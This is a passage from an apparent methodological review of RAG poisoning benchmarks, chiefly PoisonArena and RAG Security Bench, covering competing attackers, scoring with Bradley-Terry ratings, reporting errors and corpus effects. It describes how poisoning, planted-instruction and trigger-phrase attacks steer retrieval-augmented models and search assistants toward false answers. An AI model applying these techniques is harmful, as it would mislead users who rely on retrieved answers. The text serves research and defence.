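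Much of the remaining shortfall is due to GASLITE. In the paired tests, no opponent succeeded against it more than 0.2% of the time. If all group sizes are equally likely, GASLITE takes part in 69% of the rounds that any other attack enters, so the others have a realistic chance of winning only the remaining 31%. White-box PoisonedRAG's 12% corresponds to winning about 40% of the rounds without GASLITE. The m-ASR of the other six attacks therefore depends heavily on whether GASLITE is included, and adding another attack as strong would change the whole column again.

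Chen and colleagues conclude that methods developed for a single attacker may become "entirely ineffective" when many rivals target a query, though no contest had more than seven attackers. ContentPoison is almost entirely ineffective against even one rival, but the other methods are not. For example, against opponents other than GASLITE, both versions of PoisonedRAG succeeded in between 30% and 88% of the paired tests on Llama 3 8B.

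Two competing attacks can both succeed in the same test. When white-box PoisonedRAG competed with AdvDecoding on Llama 3.2 3B, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 70% of the tests and AdvDecoding succeeded in 52% of them. If only one attack could succeed in each test, these rates would total at most 100%. They total 122%, so at least 22% of the replies must have contained both false answers.

When GASLITE was paired with rival attacks, the rivals failed almost completely, but users were no better off. The system still gave a planted answer about 87% of the time, as it did when GASLITE was the only attack.

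### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published figures for GASLITE contradict each other. Chen and colleagues write, both in the paper and on its project page, that GASLITE's F1 falls to about 0.2 with four attackers, below CorpusPoison's. In their main results, however, GASLITE's F1 is 0.9955 in random groups and never below 0.99 in the paired tests. An F1 of 0.2 would mean one document in the top five, which is hard to reconcile with an ASR above 80%. The description fits white-box PoisonedRAG, whose F1 in random groups was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for CorpusPoison, so the text most likely attributes PoisonedRAG's result to GASLITE.

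GASLITE's m-ASR is a more serious problem. If GASLITE holds 99.55% of the places, the generator receives almost the same documents as it would if GASLITE were the only attacker, so it should give GASLITE's answer about 87% of the time, as it did in the paired tests. The reported figure is 57.7%. Rivals cannot have caused the difference, because their documents hardly ever reached the generator. The same thing happened with every other generator that Chen and colleagues tried in random groups, which suggests that the procedure for those rounds differed, perhaps in the choice of target answers or in how wins were recorded. Until someone finds the cause, GASLITE's drop from 87% to 58% should not count as evidence that competition weakens it. The other six attacks may have lost some success for the same reason.

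The third discrepancy is in the test with ten retrieved documents. GASLITE had an F1 of 0.667 alone, the maximum for five planted documents and ten places, but scored 0.50 in random groups. Any document in the top five is also in the top ten, so an attack that fills the top five in the main test must still have all its documents retrieved here, and its F1 should still be close to 0.667. Five documents out of ten is a precision of exactly 0.50, so the random-group column probably reports precision rather than F1. If so, it understates every attack's retrieval in groups compared with its retrieval alone.

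Smaller errors include what looks like a misprint in the GPT-4o results, where ContentPoison has the second-highest θ although it won only 0.1% of its rounds. These problems don't undermine the evidence for the slot mechanism, which the paired tests demonstrate on their own, but they are a reason to trust the paired results more than those from the random groups.

### Other generators

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on five closed or larger models, using documents tuned on an open model. For four of the five, the table lists each attack's success when used alone, then its success in random groups. It omits GPT-3.5, an older model that behaved similarly.

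| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 80% → 46% | 91% → 52% | 90% → 51% | 92% → 56% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 73% → 11% | 90% → 16% | 88% → 10% | 88% → 16% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 63% → 8% | 91% → 12% | 92% → 9% | 86% → 12% |
| AdvDecoding | 59% → 8% | 87% → 17% | 57% → 10% | 59% → 15% |
| CorpusPoison | 22% → 3% | 61% → 11% | 35% → 5% | 33% → 8% |
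| ContentPoison | 27% → 0.1% | 10% → 0.1% | 10% → 0.2% | 18% → 0.0% |
| GARAG | 7% → 3% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 2% | 9% → 2% |

More capable generators were not generally safer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave AdvDecoding's answer 87% of the time, compared with 49% for Llama 3 8B, perhaps because it follows the supplied documents more faithfully. On Claude, GASLITE and the two versions of PoisonedRAG were within one point of each other when run alone, and differed by more only when they competed. AdvDecoding ranked fourth of the seven alone and second in competition, though its lead over white-box PoisonedRAG was less than a point. On GPT-4o, black-box PoisonedRAG kept a negligible lead over AdvDecoding, so the one reversal in the main results did not occur there.

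Chen and colleagues conclude that the effects of competition are essentially independent of a model's size or strength. For retrieval, this is true by design, because the generator plays no part in it, so the F1 scores in groups are identical for all the models in the table. The retriever is more likely to matter, but all of these tests used Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack. They don't show whether GASLITE would shut out its rivals on a retriever where its documents outrank the rest by less.

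GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025. A model released in 2026 might be better at detecting disagreement between its sources, and might report it or decline to answer. Attackers who share the top five places would then succeed less often, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who fills all five, since the documents would agree.

### Rival manipulators in search and shopping

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) add to PoisonArena's evidence on what happens when several parties manipulate the same system. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, they attacked two commercial services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, by setting up web pages for fictitious products and adding text meant to make the language model recommend one product over the others. When the choice included cameras from established brands such as Nikon, a single attack raised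 the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%, slightly above that of the real ones.

Nestaas and colleagues then asked each service to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. A page did better with an attack than without one, however many of its rivals already contained one. But as more pages contained attacks, all four products received fewer recommendations than when none did. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. Perplexity, running on Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

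This result adds two things to PoisonArena's. First, the attacks interfered with each other. The services could recommend more than one product, so the total did not have to fall, whereas some of the fall is unavoidable when attackers compete for a single answer. Second, the loss must have come from how the model handled conflicting text, because the test queries named the researchers' own website and the model therefore saw all the competing pages. Competition can thus weaken attacks even when every competing page is retrieved, at least for recommendations and for attacks that give the model instructions.

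*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, a game-theoretic paper from 2025, treats such rivalry as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate, though this result comes from a model of the market rather than from observations of how sellers behave.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied legitimate edits, such as making a page more fluent or adding a summary at the top. They measured how many positions earlier the language model cited a page after the edit, using more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general topics. For each of the two best methods, they raised the number of pages using it from one to ten. The average gain per page shrank steadily and approached zero when every page used the method.

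That end point is close to inevitable, because when one page moves up the order of citations, another moves down. The gains were also small to begin with. Only three of 54 tests with a single adopter showed a statistically significant gain, and the largest was about a third of a position. The steady decline is therefore a weak parallel to the steep falls in PoisonArena.

Among the shopping queries, moving a page to the top of the model's input list brought its citation forward by 2.8 positions, far more than any rewriting did. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimisation, which aims at retrieval rank, still matters most, and GASLITE's success is consistent with this. But the top position isn't always the best. When Nestaas and colleagues put text on one page to promote a different page, it worked most often if the page carrying the text came last in the list. Retrieval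 F1 would not capture either of these position effects.

In both of these studies, the rivals all used the same kind of method. PoisonArena does not include this case, although Chen and colleagues expect methods to spread from one party to others. If GASLITE is the strongest method, well-informed rivals would all choose it. Their documents would then have similar retrieval scores and would probably share the places in the retrieved results, so GASLITE's 87% against weaker methods does not show how it would perform against itself.

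## Scoring a contest between attackers

Attack success rate (ASR) has a clear meaning for a single attacker once the experimenter has fixed the system and the questions, but when several attackers compete, each attack's score also depends on its opponents. Chen and colleagues report two scores for contests in PoisonArena. One is m-ASR, a success rate, and the other is θ, a measure of strength fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also common in sports rankings. Neither score measures how often users receive a false answer.

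### A success rate that depends on the opponents

An attack's m-ASR is the number of rounds it wins divided by the number it enters. If S is a group of attackers that includes attacker i, then

m-ASR(i) = Σ P(S | i takes part) × P(i wins | S),

where the sum runs over all such groups. The second factor depends on the attacks. The first depends only on how the experimenter draws the groups.

In the paired tests on Llama 3 8B, AdvDecoding's success rate depended heavily on its opponent. It succeeded in 61% of its tests against ContentPoison and 48% against GARAG, an average of 55%. Against white-box PoisonedRAG and GASLITE, it succeeded in 30% and 0.15%, an average of 15%. A researcher who tested AdvDecoding against two rivals could report either average as its m-ASR, depending on which two they chose.

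An attacker's score also depends on the number of opponents and how the experimenter varies it. Chen and colleagues' description of their random groups fits two procedures. The earlier figure of 22% for seven equally strong attackers holds if the experimenters draw the group size first, with every size equally likely. If they instead draw from all 120 possible groups, small groups come up more often, because there are 35 groups of three and only one of seven, and the figure rises to 27%.

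### How PoisonArena runs a round

At the end of each round of the random-group tests, the procedure raises θ for the attackers whose answers appear in the reply and lowers it for the rest. It then starts again with a new question and group. It stops when the ranking of attackers by θ has stayed the same for a set number of rounds, for example 50.

An attacker has an advantage if its assigned wrong answer is more plausible than its rival's. For example, K2 is easier to pass off as the world's highest mountain than Ben Nevis. Repeating each contest with the answers reassigned corrects for this, and the published figures show that the paired tests did so. Allowing for rounding, every success rate for Llama 3 8B is a multiple of 1/2,000, which is consistent with running 100 questions 20 times each, once for every way of assigning two of five wrong answers to two attackers.

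Trying every assignment soon takes too many runs, since seven attackers can be given one answer each from a set of seven in 5,040 ways. Passing each answer to the next attacker after every run gives each attacker each answer once in seven runs. Reassigning answers removes a bias, but it adds no new questions, so it does little to reduce sampling error.

Substring matching determines the winners, with GPT-3.5 as an additional judge for open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues compared this automatic judging with human judgement in tests with a single attacker. On Natural Questions, human judges put black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate at 82%, compared with 76% under automatic judging, but both methods gave AdvDecoding 50%. An error that affects one attack more than another can decide a close contest. AdvDecoding's five-point win over black-box PoisonedRAG, for example, is smaller than the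 six-point undercount for PoisonedRAG in the single-attacker tests.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, θ. The probability that attacker i beats attacker j is

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Dividing top and bottom by e^θᵢ shows that the probability depends only on the difference θᵢ − θⱼ. A difference of 0 means an even contest, 1 gives the stronger attacker a 73% chance of winning, and 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on another scale.

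The formula covers two competitors, but a PoisonArena round may have seven. Chen and colleagues therefore treat each round as a set of pairs in which every winner has beaten every loser. If W is the set of winners and L the set of losers, the log-likelihood of the round is

Σ(i in W) Σ(j in L) log[ e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) ].

Statisticians call this conversion rank breaking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives an example in which *a* wins a round against *b* and *c*, and the result becomes "*a* beats *b*" and "*a* beats *c*". The round provides no comparison between *b* and *c*.

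After each round, the procedure moves every θ a small step in the direction that makes the observed result more likely. Suppose i beats j, and the model gave this result probability p. The derivative of log p is

- for the winner: e^θⱼ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 − p
- for the loser: −e^θⱼ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = −(1 − p)

The winner's θ rises by as much as the loser's falls, and both change little when the result was expected. If the model gave the winner a probability p of winning, the loser's θ should fall by 1 − p times the step size. The paper misprints the loser's formula with the winner's exponential in the numerator, which replaces 1 − p with p. For example, if GASLITE beats AdvDecoding when the model gives GASLITE an 86% chance, AdvDecoding's θ should fall by 0.14 times the step size, but under the printed formula it would fall by 0.86 times.

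The published θ values give a clue to which formula the code used, because the correct formula keeps their sum constant. The sum is zero in the main results and in the tests with the InstructRAG defence and with ten retrieved documents, so those runs probably started every attacker at zero and used the correct formula. For the five closed or larger generators and for the multilingual mMARCO questions, the sums lie between −6.4 and −8.3. In all six of those tables, GASLITE is slightly above zero and every other attack is far below. The printed formula would tend to produce this pattern because it repeatedly lowers the θ values of regular losers by large steps. A different starting value would explain the pattern only if it varied from table to table.

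### Testing θ against the paired results

A fitted θ implies a win rate for every pair of attacks, and one can compare these rates with the results of the paired tests. The last column of the table gives the first attack's share of all successes in each pairing.

| Pairing | First attack's win rate implied by θ | ASR in paired tests | First attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE v. AdvDecoding | 86% | 87% v. 0.15% | 99.8% |
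| GASLITE v. PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 83% | 87% v. 0.05% | 99.9% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) v. AdvDecoding | 56% | 57% v. 30% | 66% |
| AdvDecoding v. PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 52% | 39% v. 34% | 54% |
| AdvDecoding v. ContentPoison | 60% | 61% v. 3% | 95% |
| ContentPoison v. GARAG | 51% | 29% v. 7.5% | 79% |

θ orders the attacks correctly. In all 21 pairings on Llama 3 8B, the attack with the higher θ also won more of the paired tests. But in all 21 it implies a closer contest than the one that took place. The share in the last column counts a joint win for both sides, and leaving joint wins out would make the real contests look more one-sided still.

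Multiplying all the differences between attacks by the same factor would not make them match the paired results, because the factor needed is 1.7 for AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG, 4.7 for GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG, and 7.7 for AdvDecoding and ContentPoison.

### Why the differences are too small

The most likely cause is the stopping rule, because the order can settle long before the values do. Suppose there are only two attackers, both start at zero, and the first wins every round. The order is stable from the first round, so the procedure stops after 50 rounds. With a step size of 0.01, the fitted values then imply that the first attacker has a 61% chance of winning, despite never having lost. With a step size of 0.1, they imply a 90% chance, even though the step size should affect only the speed of the calculation.

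ContentPoison's score on GPT-3.5 supports this explanation. The attack won none of its rounds (its m-ASR is 0.0000). When an attack loses every round, lowering θ always improves the fit, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity. But the published value is −1.92, just below GARAG's −1.89.

A stable order is also weak evidence at the bottom of the table. If all group sizes are equally likely, ContentPoison and GARAG each enter about 32 of any 50 rounds. At their published success rates, their expected combined total is less than one win per 50 rounds, so their order can easily stay the same because neither has won.

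Rank breaking adds to the problem. When GASLITE wins a round with six attackers, the round yields five comparisons, all involving GASLITE. AdvDecoding wins about one round in nine and ContentPoison fewer than one in a hundred, so most rounds that include both probably provide no comparison between them. This need not bias the result. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) shows that if one strength per competitor describes contests of every size, an analyst may treat the extracted pairs as ordinary Bradley-Terry results. But having few comparisons slows the updates, so stopping early leaves the values close to where they started. The pairs from one round also depend on each other, so five comparisons from a single GASLITE win are weaker evidence than five separate contests.

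A better method is to save all the results and fit the ratings to them at once. Elo ratings that change after each contest can depend on the order of the contests, so *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models on questions about scientific literature, fits a logistic regression to all its comparisons. It repeats the fit on 100 random resamples of the data to obtain confidence intervals. A poisoning benchmark could do the same, but it should resample whole questions, since rounds on the same question are likely to have similar results.

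### What one strength per attacker assumes

Even a perfect fit would not reproduce the paired results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition under which a single rating per player can generate a set of win rates. For any three players i, j and k,

log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i beats j. In other words, the odds must multiply: if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A has to beat C by 6 to 1.

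PoisonArena's results are far from meeting this condition. Black-box PoisonedRAG beat CorpusPoison by 1.9 to 1, and CorpusPoison beat GARAG by 4.5 to 1. The odds for PoisonedRAG against GARAG should therefore be about 8.6 to 1, but they were 181 to 1. GARAG is an awkward case because it gets credit for stray wrong answers, but replacing it with ContentPoison gives a similar result, with about 8 to 1 expected and 100 to 1 observed. The gap is probably due to retrieval. GARAG had an average of 0.7 documents in the top five against CorpusPoison and 0.2 against PoisonedRAG. CorpusPoison seems to leave room in the top five for weak rivals on some questions, and a single strength score for each attack can't represent that advantage.

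*The Network HHD* (2020), a mathematical study of tournaments, distinguishes transitive tournaments from "perfectly transitive" ones. A tournament is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It is perfectly transitive only if the sizes of the win rates are also consistent with one another. PoisonArena's seven attacks are transitive on all four generators with published paired results, but not perfectly transitive, so θ can rank them without predicting how often they win.

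Results between other attacks might not even be transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three moves the same rating, so it predicts an even contest every time, although each match between two different moves has a certain winner. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same kind of cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo's predictions had the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

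Retrieval poisoning could produce such a cycle. Suppose attack A's documents rank highest but are the least persuasive, B's rank lowest but are the most persuasive, and C's are in the middle on both counts. A could beat B by pushing B's documents out of the top five. If B and C share the top five, B wins because its text is more persuasive, and if C and A share it, C wins for the same reason. The example is plausible because CorpusPoison's defeats show that good text can win with a minority of the places.

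When attacks beat one another in a cycle, the ranking also depends on which pairs meet most often. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that if rock plays scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the Bradley-Terry model will rank rock first. PoisonArena's random draws largely prevent this. A league table assembled from different papers could be skewed in this way, because each paper chooses its own rivals.

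### Third parties, joint wins and rounds without a winner

Using one θ for groups of any size also assumes that a third attacker doesn't change the relative chances of the other two. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) traces the Bradley-Terry model to this assumption, known as Luce's axiom. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to larger groups, where attacker i wins with probability e^θᵢ divided by the sum of e^θ over all attackers in the group.

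The assumption is doubtful because the number of retrieved documents is fixed. When only two attackers competed, black-box PoisonedRAG beat CorpusPoison with fewer than half of the retrieved documents. If a third attacker took the top two places and CorpusPoison's documents ranked above PoisonedRAG's, CorpusPoison would keep all three remaining places and PoisonedRAG would have none. CorpusPoison would then do better than PoisonedRAG.

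The basic model also does not allow for ties. PoisonArena lets several attackers win a round, credits each with beating every loser, and records no comparison between the winners. *SciArena* counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two strengths together. The Davidson-Luce model adds parameters for how often two or more competitors win jointly. According to *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), this may become impractical when more than four competitors can tie, but few replies are likely to contain five false answers.

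If every attacker loses, θ stays the same because there is no winner to compare with a loser. An attack that beats its rival in 50% of tests, with no winner in the rest, therefore has the same θ in the long run as one that does so in 2%, although the first misleads users 25 times as often. m-ASR, in contrast, counts a round with no winner as a failure for every attacker.

One way to include these rounds would be to add "no attacker" as a competitor with θ fixed at zero. Each attack's strength would then follow from its success rate when it attacks alone, and the model could use those strengths to predict contests. The predictions fail badly for the two strongest attacks, GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG, which succeed 87% and 84% of the time alone. When they meet, the model predicts success rates of 52% for GASLITE and 41% for PoisonedRAG, but the observed rates were 87% and 0.05%. The contest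 for retrieved places therefore needs its own model, and the lack of a "no attacker" category is not the main defect.

### Comparing θ between experiments

Adding the same number to every θ leaves the implied win rates unchanged, so Balduzzi and colleagues require ratings to sum to zero. Without such a rule, values from different tables are not comparable. White-box PoisonedRAG's θ drops from 0.11 in the main results to −1.13 with GPT-3.5 as the generator, but only from 0.11 to 0.06 after subtracting each table's average.

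Even centred θ values depend on which attacks are in the table, because adding a weak attack raises the values of all the others. If the runs also stopped at different distances from their best fits, the differences in θ between attacks are not comparable across runs either.

The rankings by θ and by win rate agree in the main results but not everywhere, although Chen and colleagues write that they agree. With InstructRAG in place, black-box PoisonedRAG won 5.1% of its rounds and CorpusPoison won 2.6%, yet PoisonedRAG had the lower θ (−0.69 against −0.40). ContentPoison's θ on GPT-4o, apparently a misprint, is another exception. It is printed as −1.18, compared with −1.5 to −1.9 on the other closed or larger generators. A reader who had only the GPT-4o θ values could not have noticed the discrepancy.

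### Alternatives to a single score

For seven attacks, the simplest alternative is to publish results for all 21 pairings with confidence intervals. The PoisonArena paper gives two success rates per pairing, but four figures would be better: how often only the first attack succeeded, only the second, both, and neither. Results should also be reported separately for two, three, four or more attackers, because an average over group sizes mixes the effect of an attack's strength with the effect of how many rivals it faced.

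A benchmark that needs strengths can use the method in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022), which gives confidence intervals for both strengths and ranks when each contest has a fixed number of competitors and one winner. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) gives sets of plausible ranks that are valid even for small samples. Such a set could show that ContentPoison and GARAG, with θ values of −0.53 and −0.56, may each be sixth or seventh. Both methods assume the Plackett-Luce model, so they measure uncertainty about the strengths but don't correct the model's other faults.

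Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo to handle cycles. It adds to each player's rating a short list of numbers describing how the player's results depend on the opponent. On eight Go programs, the method cut the error in predicted win rates from 0.85 to 0.35 and correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings of the AlphaGo cycle.

They also address the problem that an experimenter can inflate a player's Elo rating by adding many copies of an opponent it beats, and can inflate m-ASR in the same way. Their remedy, Nash averaging, uses a game in which two people each pick an attack and the stronger attack wins. It scores every attack against the game's optimal mixture of picks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compares rating methods, lists immunity to copies among the method's main advantages.

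Nash averaging would produce a poor ranking for PoisonArena. GASLITE beats every other attack, so the optimal mixture contains only GASLITE, and the other six attacks would be ranked solely by their results against it. On Llama 3 8B, CorpusPoison would come second with four successes in 2,000 tests, and AdvDecoding third with three. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the related criticism that Nash averaging may evaluate players on only a few of the available tasks. It also notes that copies can still distort multidimensional Elo. It treats each task as a voter who ranks the players. In poisoning, each question could provide a ranking of the attacks, but many of these rankings would be ties.

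When Chen and colleagues compare the costs of the attacks, they instead rescale θ, m-ASR, s-ASR and the two retrieval scores and add them into one "performance" figure. For CorpusPoison, this combines good retrieval with weak text and hides why it loses.

### Total attack success

All of these scores describe attackers. For users, it matters little which attacker has won. Total attack success is the share of queries for which the system gives at least one attacker's target answer. For two attackers,

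total = ASR(first) + ASR(second) − share of replies with both answers.

Without the last term, one can only give limits for the total. It is at least the higher of the two success rates, and equals that rate if the weaker attack succeeds only in joint wins. It is at most the sum of the two rates or 100%, whichever is lower. The table gives these limits for four pairings on Llama 3 8B.

| Attackers | ASR in paired tests | Total attack success | Stronger attack alone |
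|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE and AdvDecoding | 87.0%, 0.15% | 87% | 87% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) and AdvDecoding | 57.1%, 29.7% | 57–87% | 84% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box and black-box) | 62.3%, 29.6% | 62–92% | 84% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) and CorpusPoison | 47.3%, 24.8% | 47–72% | 74% |

White-box PoisonedRAG's success rate falls from 84% to 57% when AdvDecoding is used alongside it. This drop does not necessarily mean that users are safer, because the published figures are also consistent with a slight increase in false answers. Recording how often both attacks succeed in the same reply would show whether false answers increased, and could be done without new runs because the experimenter already has the replies.

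If all group sizes are equally likely, at most 61% of the replies in the random groups can have contained a planted answer. Each attack then enters 64% of the rounds, and the seven m-ASR values add up to 96%, so the average round has about 0.61 winners. This limit is lower than the 87% for GASLITE alone, but it isn't good evidence that users are better off with several attackers than with only the strongest one, because it relies on GASLITE's m-ASR of 58%, which conflicts with its steady 87% in the paired tests.

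Total attack success doesn't show how many users received the correct answer either. *GuardRAG* reports accuracy beside ASR but measures both by substring matching, so a reply that names the correct answer and a false one counts towards both. With several attackers, a reply may contain the correct answer and two false ones. An experimenter can avoid double counting by placing each reply in one category: correct only, planted answers only, a mixture of correct and planted answers, a refusal, or some other error. Mixed replies need their own category because "either Everest or K2" at least shows the user that the sources disagree.

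## Standard corpora, queries and target answers

Black-box PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions is 97% in the original paper, 62% in Zhang and colleagues' RAG Security Bench, and between the two in PoisonArena. All three studies used the same retriever and the same numbers of planted and retrieved documents. The table lists the main settings that differed.

| Setting | Zou and colleagues | PoisonArena | RAG Security Bench |
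|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | PaLM 2 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Source of the wrong answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4o, with a check by hand | GPT-4o-mini |
| Questions | 100 at random | 100 at random, excluding those with few plausible answers | 100 at random, excluding those that already get the target answer without an attack |
| Judge | Substring matching | Substring matching | GPT-4o-mini |
| ASR | 97% | 74% | 62% |

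### The models behind an attack's score

Zhang and colleagues ran the original code and tried to find out why their result was so much lower. They couldn't repeat the original test exactly because PaLM 2 was no longer available, so they separately varied the generator and the "writer", the model that composes the planted texts. With GPT-4.1 as the writer instead of GPT-4o-mini, ASR rose from 62% to 84%, although retrieval did not improve. GPT-4o-mini had often failed to produce a text that led to the target answer within the permitted number of tries. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, four different generators gave rates between 81% and 84%.

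An attack's score therefore depends partly on which model the experimenter can afford to use for writing the supporting texts. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one run on Natural Questions cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and would have cost $390 with GPT-4. A benchmark can remove this difference by using the same model to write the supporting texts for every attack, as PoisonArena does with GPT-4o.

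None of the twelve combinations of stronger writers and generators exceeded 85%. The remaining 12 points may be due to PaLM 2, the choice of questions or the judge, but nobody can now test the effect of PaLM 2. A benchmark needs at least one generator whose weights researchers can download and keep, such as Llama 3 8B.

The generator's prompt also affects the results. RAG Security Bench tells the generator to answer from the retrieved texts. PoisonArena tells it to decline only if it doesn't know the answer and the texts don't contain it, which lets the model rely more on its own knowledge. Differences like this may explain why Anthropic's models perform so differently in the two benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ten generators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks much better than the others. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave black-box PoisonedRAG's target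 answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. The model version, prompt and planted texts all differed, so the results don't show which was responsible.

### The similarity measure

PoisonArena ranks documents by dot product and RAG Security Bench by cosine. The dot product of two embeddings is

a · b = |a| |b| cos(a, b),

where |a| and |b| are their lengths. Cosine ignores length. Under the dot product, an attacker who can tune a document on the retriever's weights can raise its score by making its embedding longer, without making it any closer in meaning to the question.

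The choice of similarity function can determine whether some attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested Phantom, an attack that makes the system refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. Its ASR on Natural Questions was 0% with cosine similarity and 97% with the dot product. The ASR of BadRAG, a similar attack, rose from 35% to 81%, while that of black-box PoisonedRAG, which is not tuned on the retriever, changed only from 61% to 63%. Because GASLITE is tuned on the retriever, its dominance in PoisonArena should be tested with cosine similarity before anyone treats it as a general result.

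### How much true evidence a corpus holds

RAG Security Bench covers 13 attacks. Seven are meant to make the system give a chosen false answer, three to make it refuse particular questions, and three to make it refuse whenever a trigger phrase appears. The benchmark uses five question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD (questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

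Each set also has two expansions. For every target question, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write additional texts that support the correct answer, five for the medium expansion and 30 for the large one. They put the target question at the start of each text to help the retriever find the text. The medium expansion of Natural Questions adds 500 texts, or 0.02% of the corpus. The table shows the ASR of the seven attacks that aim to produce a false answer.

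| Attack | Natural Questions | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (white-box) | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| Prompt injection (black-box) | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| AGGD | 51% | 4% | 0% |

Prompt injection plants an instruction to give the target answer. AGGD is a faster way to tune a document's wording using the retriever's weights. The two CorruptRAG attacks come from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and aim to make each document effective on its own. CorruptRAG-AK is fourth on the original corpus but far ahead on both expansions, so the amount of true evidence changes the ranking as well as the scores. It also held up best on MS MARCO, where its ASR fell from 96% to 66%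 and then 44%, while black-box PoisonedRAG's fell from 81% to 30% and then 8%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a corpus protects it passively, but their results suggest a narrower conclusion. The texts they added begin with the target question, as do the documents of black-box PoisonedRAG, so the medium expansion contains five false and five true texts of the same form. If the retriever ranked both kinds equally, half of the top five would be poisoned, and the observed share was 48%. In the large expansion, five of 35 such texts are false, so the expected share is 14%, and the observed share was 19%. The added texts therefore act much like a rival attack that promotes the true answer with the same technique and up to six times as many documents. Genuine web pages rarely begin with the user's exact question, so ordinary redundancy would probably protect a system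 less. A third expansion, with the same texts but without the question, would separate the effect of the amount of true evidence from the effect of how easily the retriever finds it.

The true texts also did well once retrieved. Black-box PoisonedRAG filled 48% of the places in the medium expansion but succeeded on only 11% of questions. Against CorpusPoison in PoisonArena, white-box PoisonedRAG filled 36% of the places and succeeded in 58% of tests. The two results come from different generators, but the gap would make sense if a model's own knowledge supports the true texts and not those of a rival attacker.

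The original corpus has the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues found that, without an attack, the top five usually contained only one text supporting the correct answer. That may be realistic for an obscure fact, but a question about a famous person or a popular product would normally have many pages that agree. No single density of correct texts suits both kinds of question, so an experimenter can count the correct texts in the top five before the attack and report ASR separately for questions with none, one, or several. PoisonArena's contests use the ordinary corpora, so it remains unknown how rivals would fare against each other when true evidence is plentiful.

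A corpus with little true evidence can also hide differences between retrievers and the effect of retrieving more texts. On the original Natural Questions corpus, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded at least 90% of the time with Contriever, ANCE and a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. On the medium expansion, it succeeded 15% of the time with Contriever, 13% with ANCE and 66% with the MS MARCO version. Retrieving more texts from the original corpus mostly added irrelevant passages and had little effect on most attacks. On the medium expansion, it helped the two CorruptRAG attacks but not the others, because the generator received more correct texts along with the poisoned ones.

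Chunking has mattered little in these comparisons because the texts are short. PoisonArena limits planted texts to 30 words on Natural Questions and 70 on MS MARCO. A benchmark with longer documents would have to publish its chunks, because moving a chunk boundary could separate a false claim from the wording that gets it retrieved.

### Questions and wrong answers for several attackers

BoolQ's yes-or-no questions can be used to test a single attacker, but not rivals promoting different false answers, because each question has only one false answer. PoisonArena provides eight wrong answers per question, which is enough for its largest groups of seven attackers.

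In their prompt for these answers, Chen and colleagues asked for short phrases that resembled the correct answer in meaning and form. The prompt's example for the capital of France lists London, Marseille and Lyon. These answers are hardly equal, because a model that has learned that London is the capital of the United Kingdom may be more likely to reject it. Chen and colleagues checked the answers by hand, but measuring how often the system accepts each one would be more reliable. An experimenter could plant the same standard text with each of the eight answers in turn and replace any that the system accepts unusually often or rarely.

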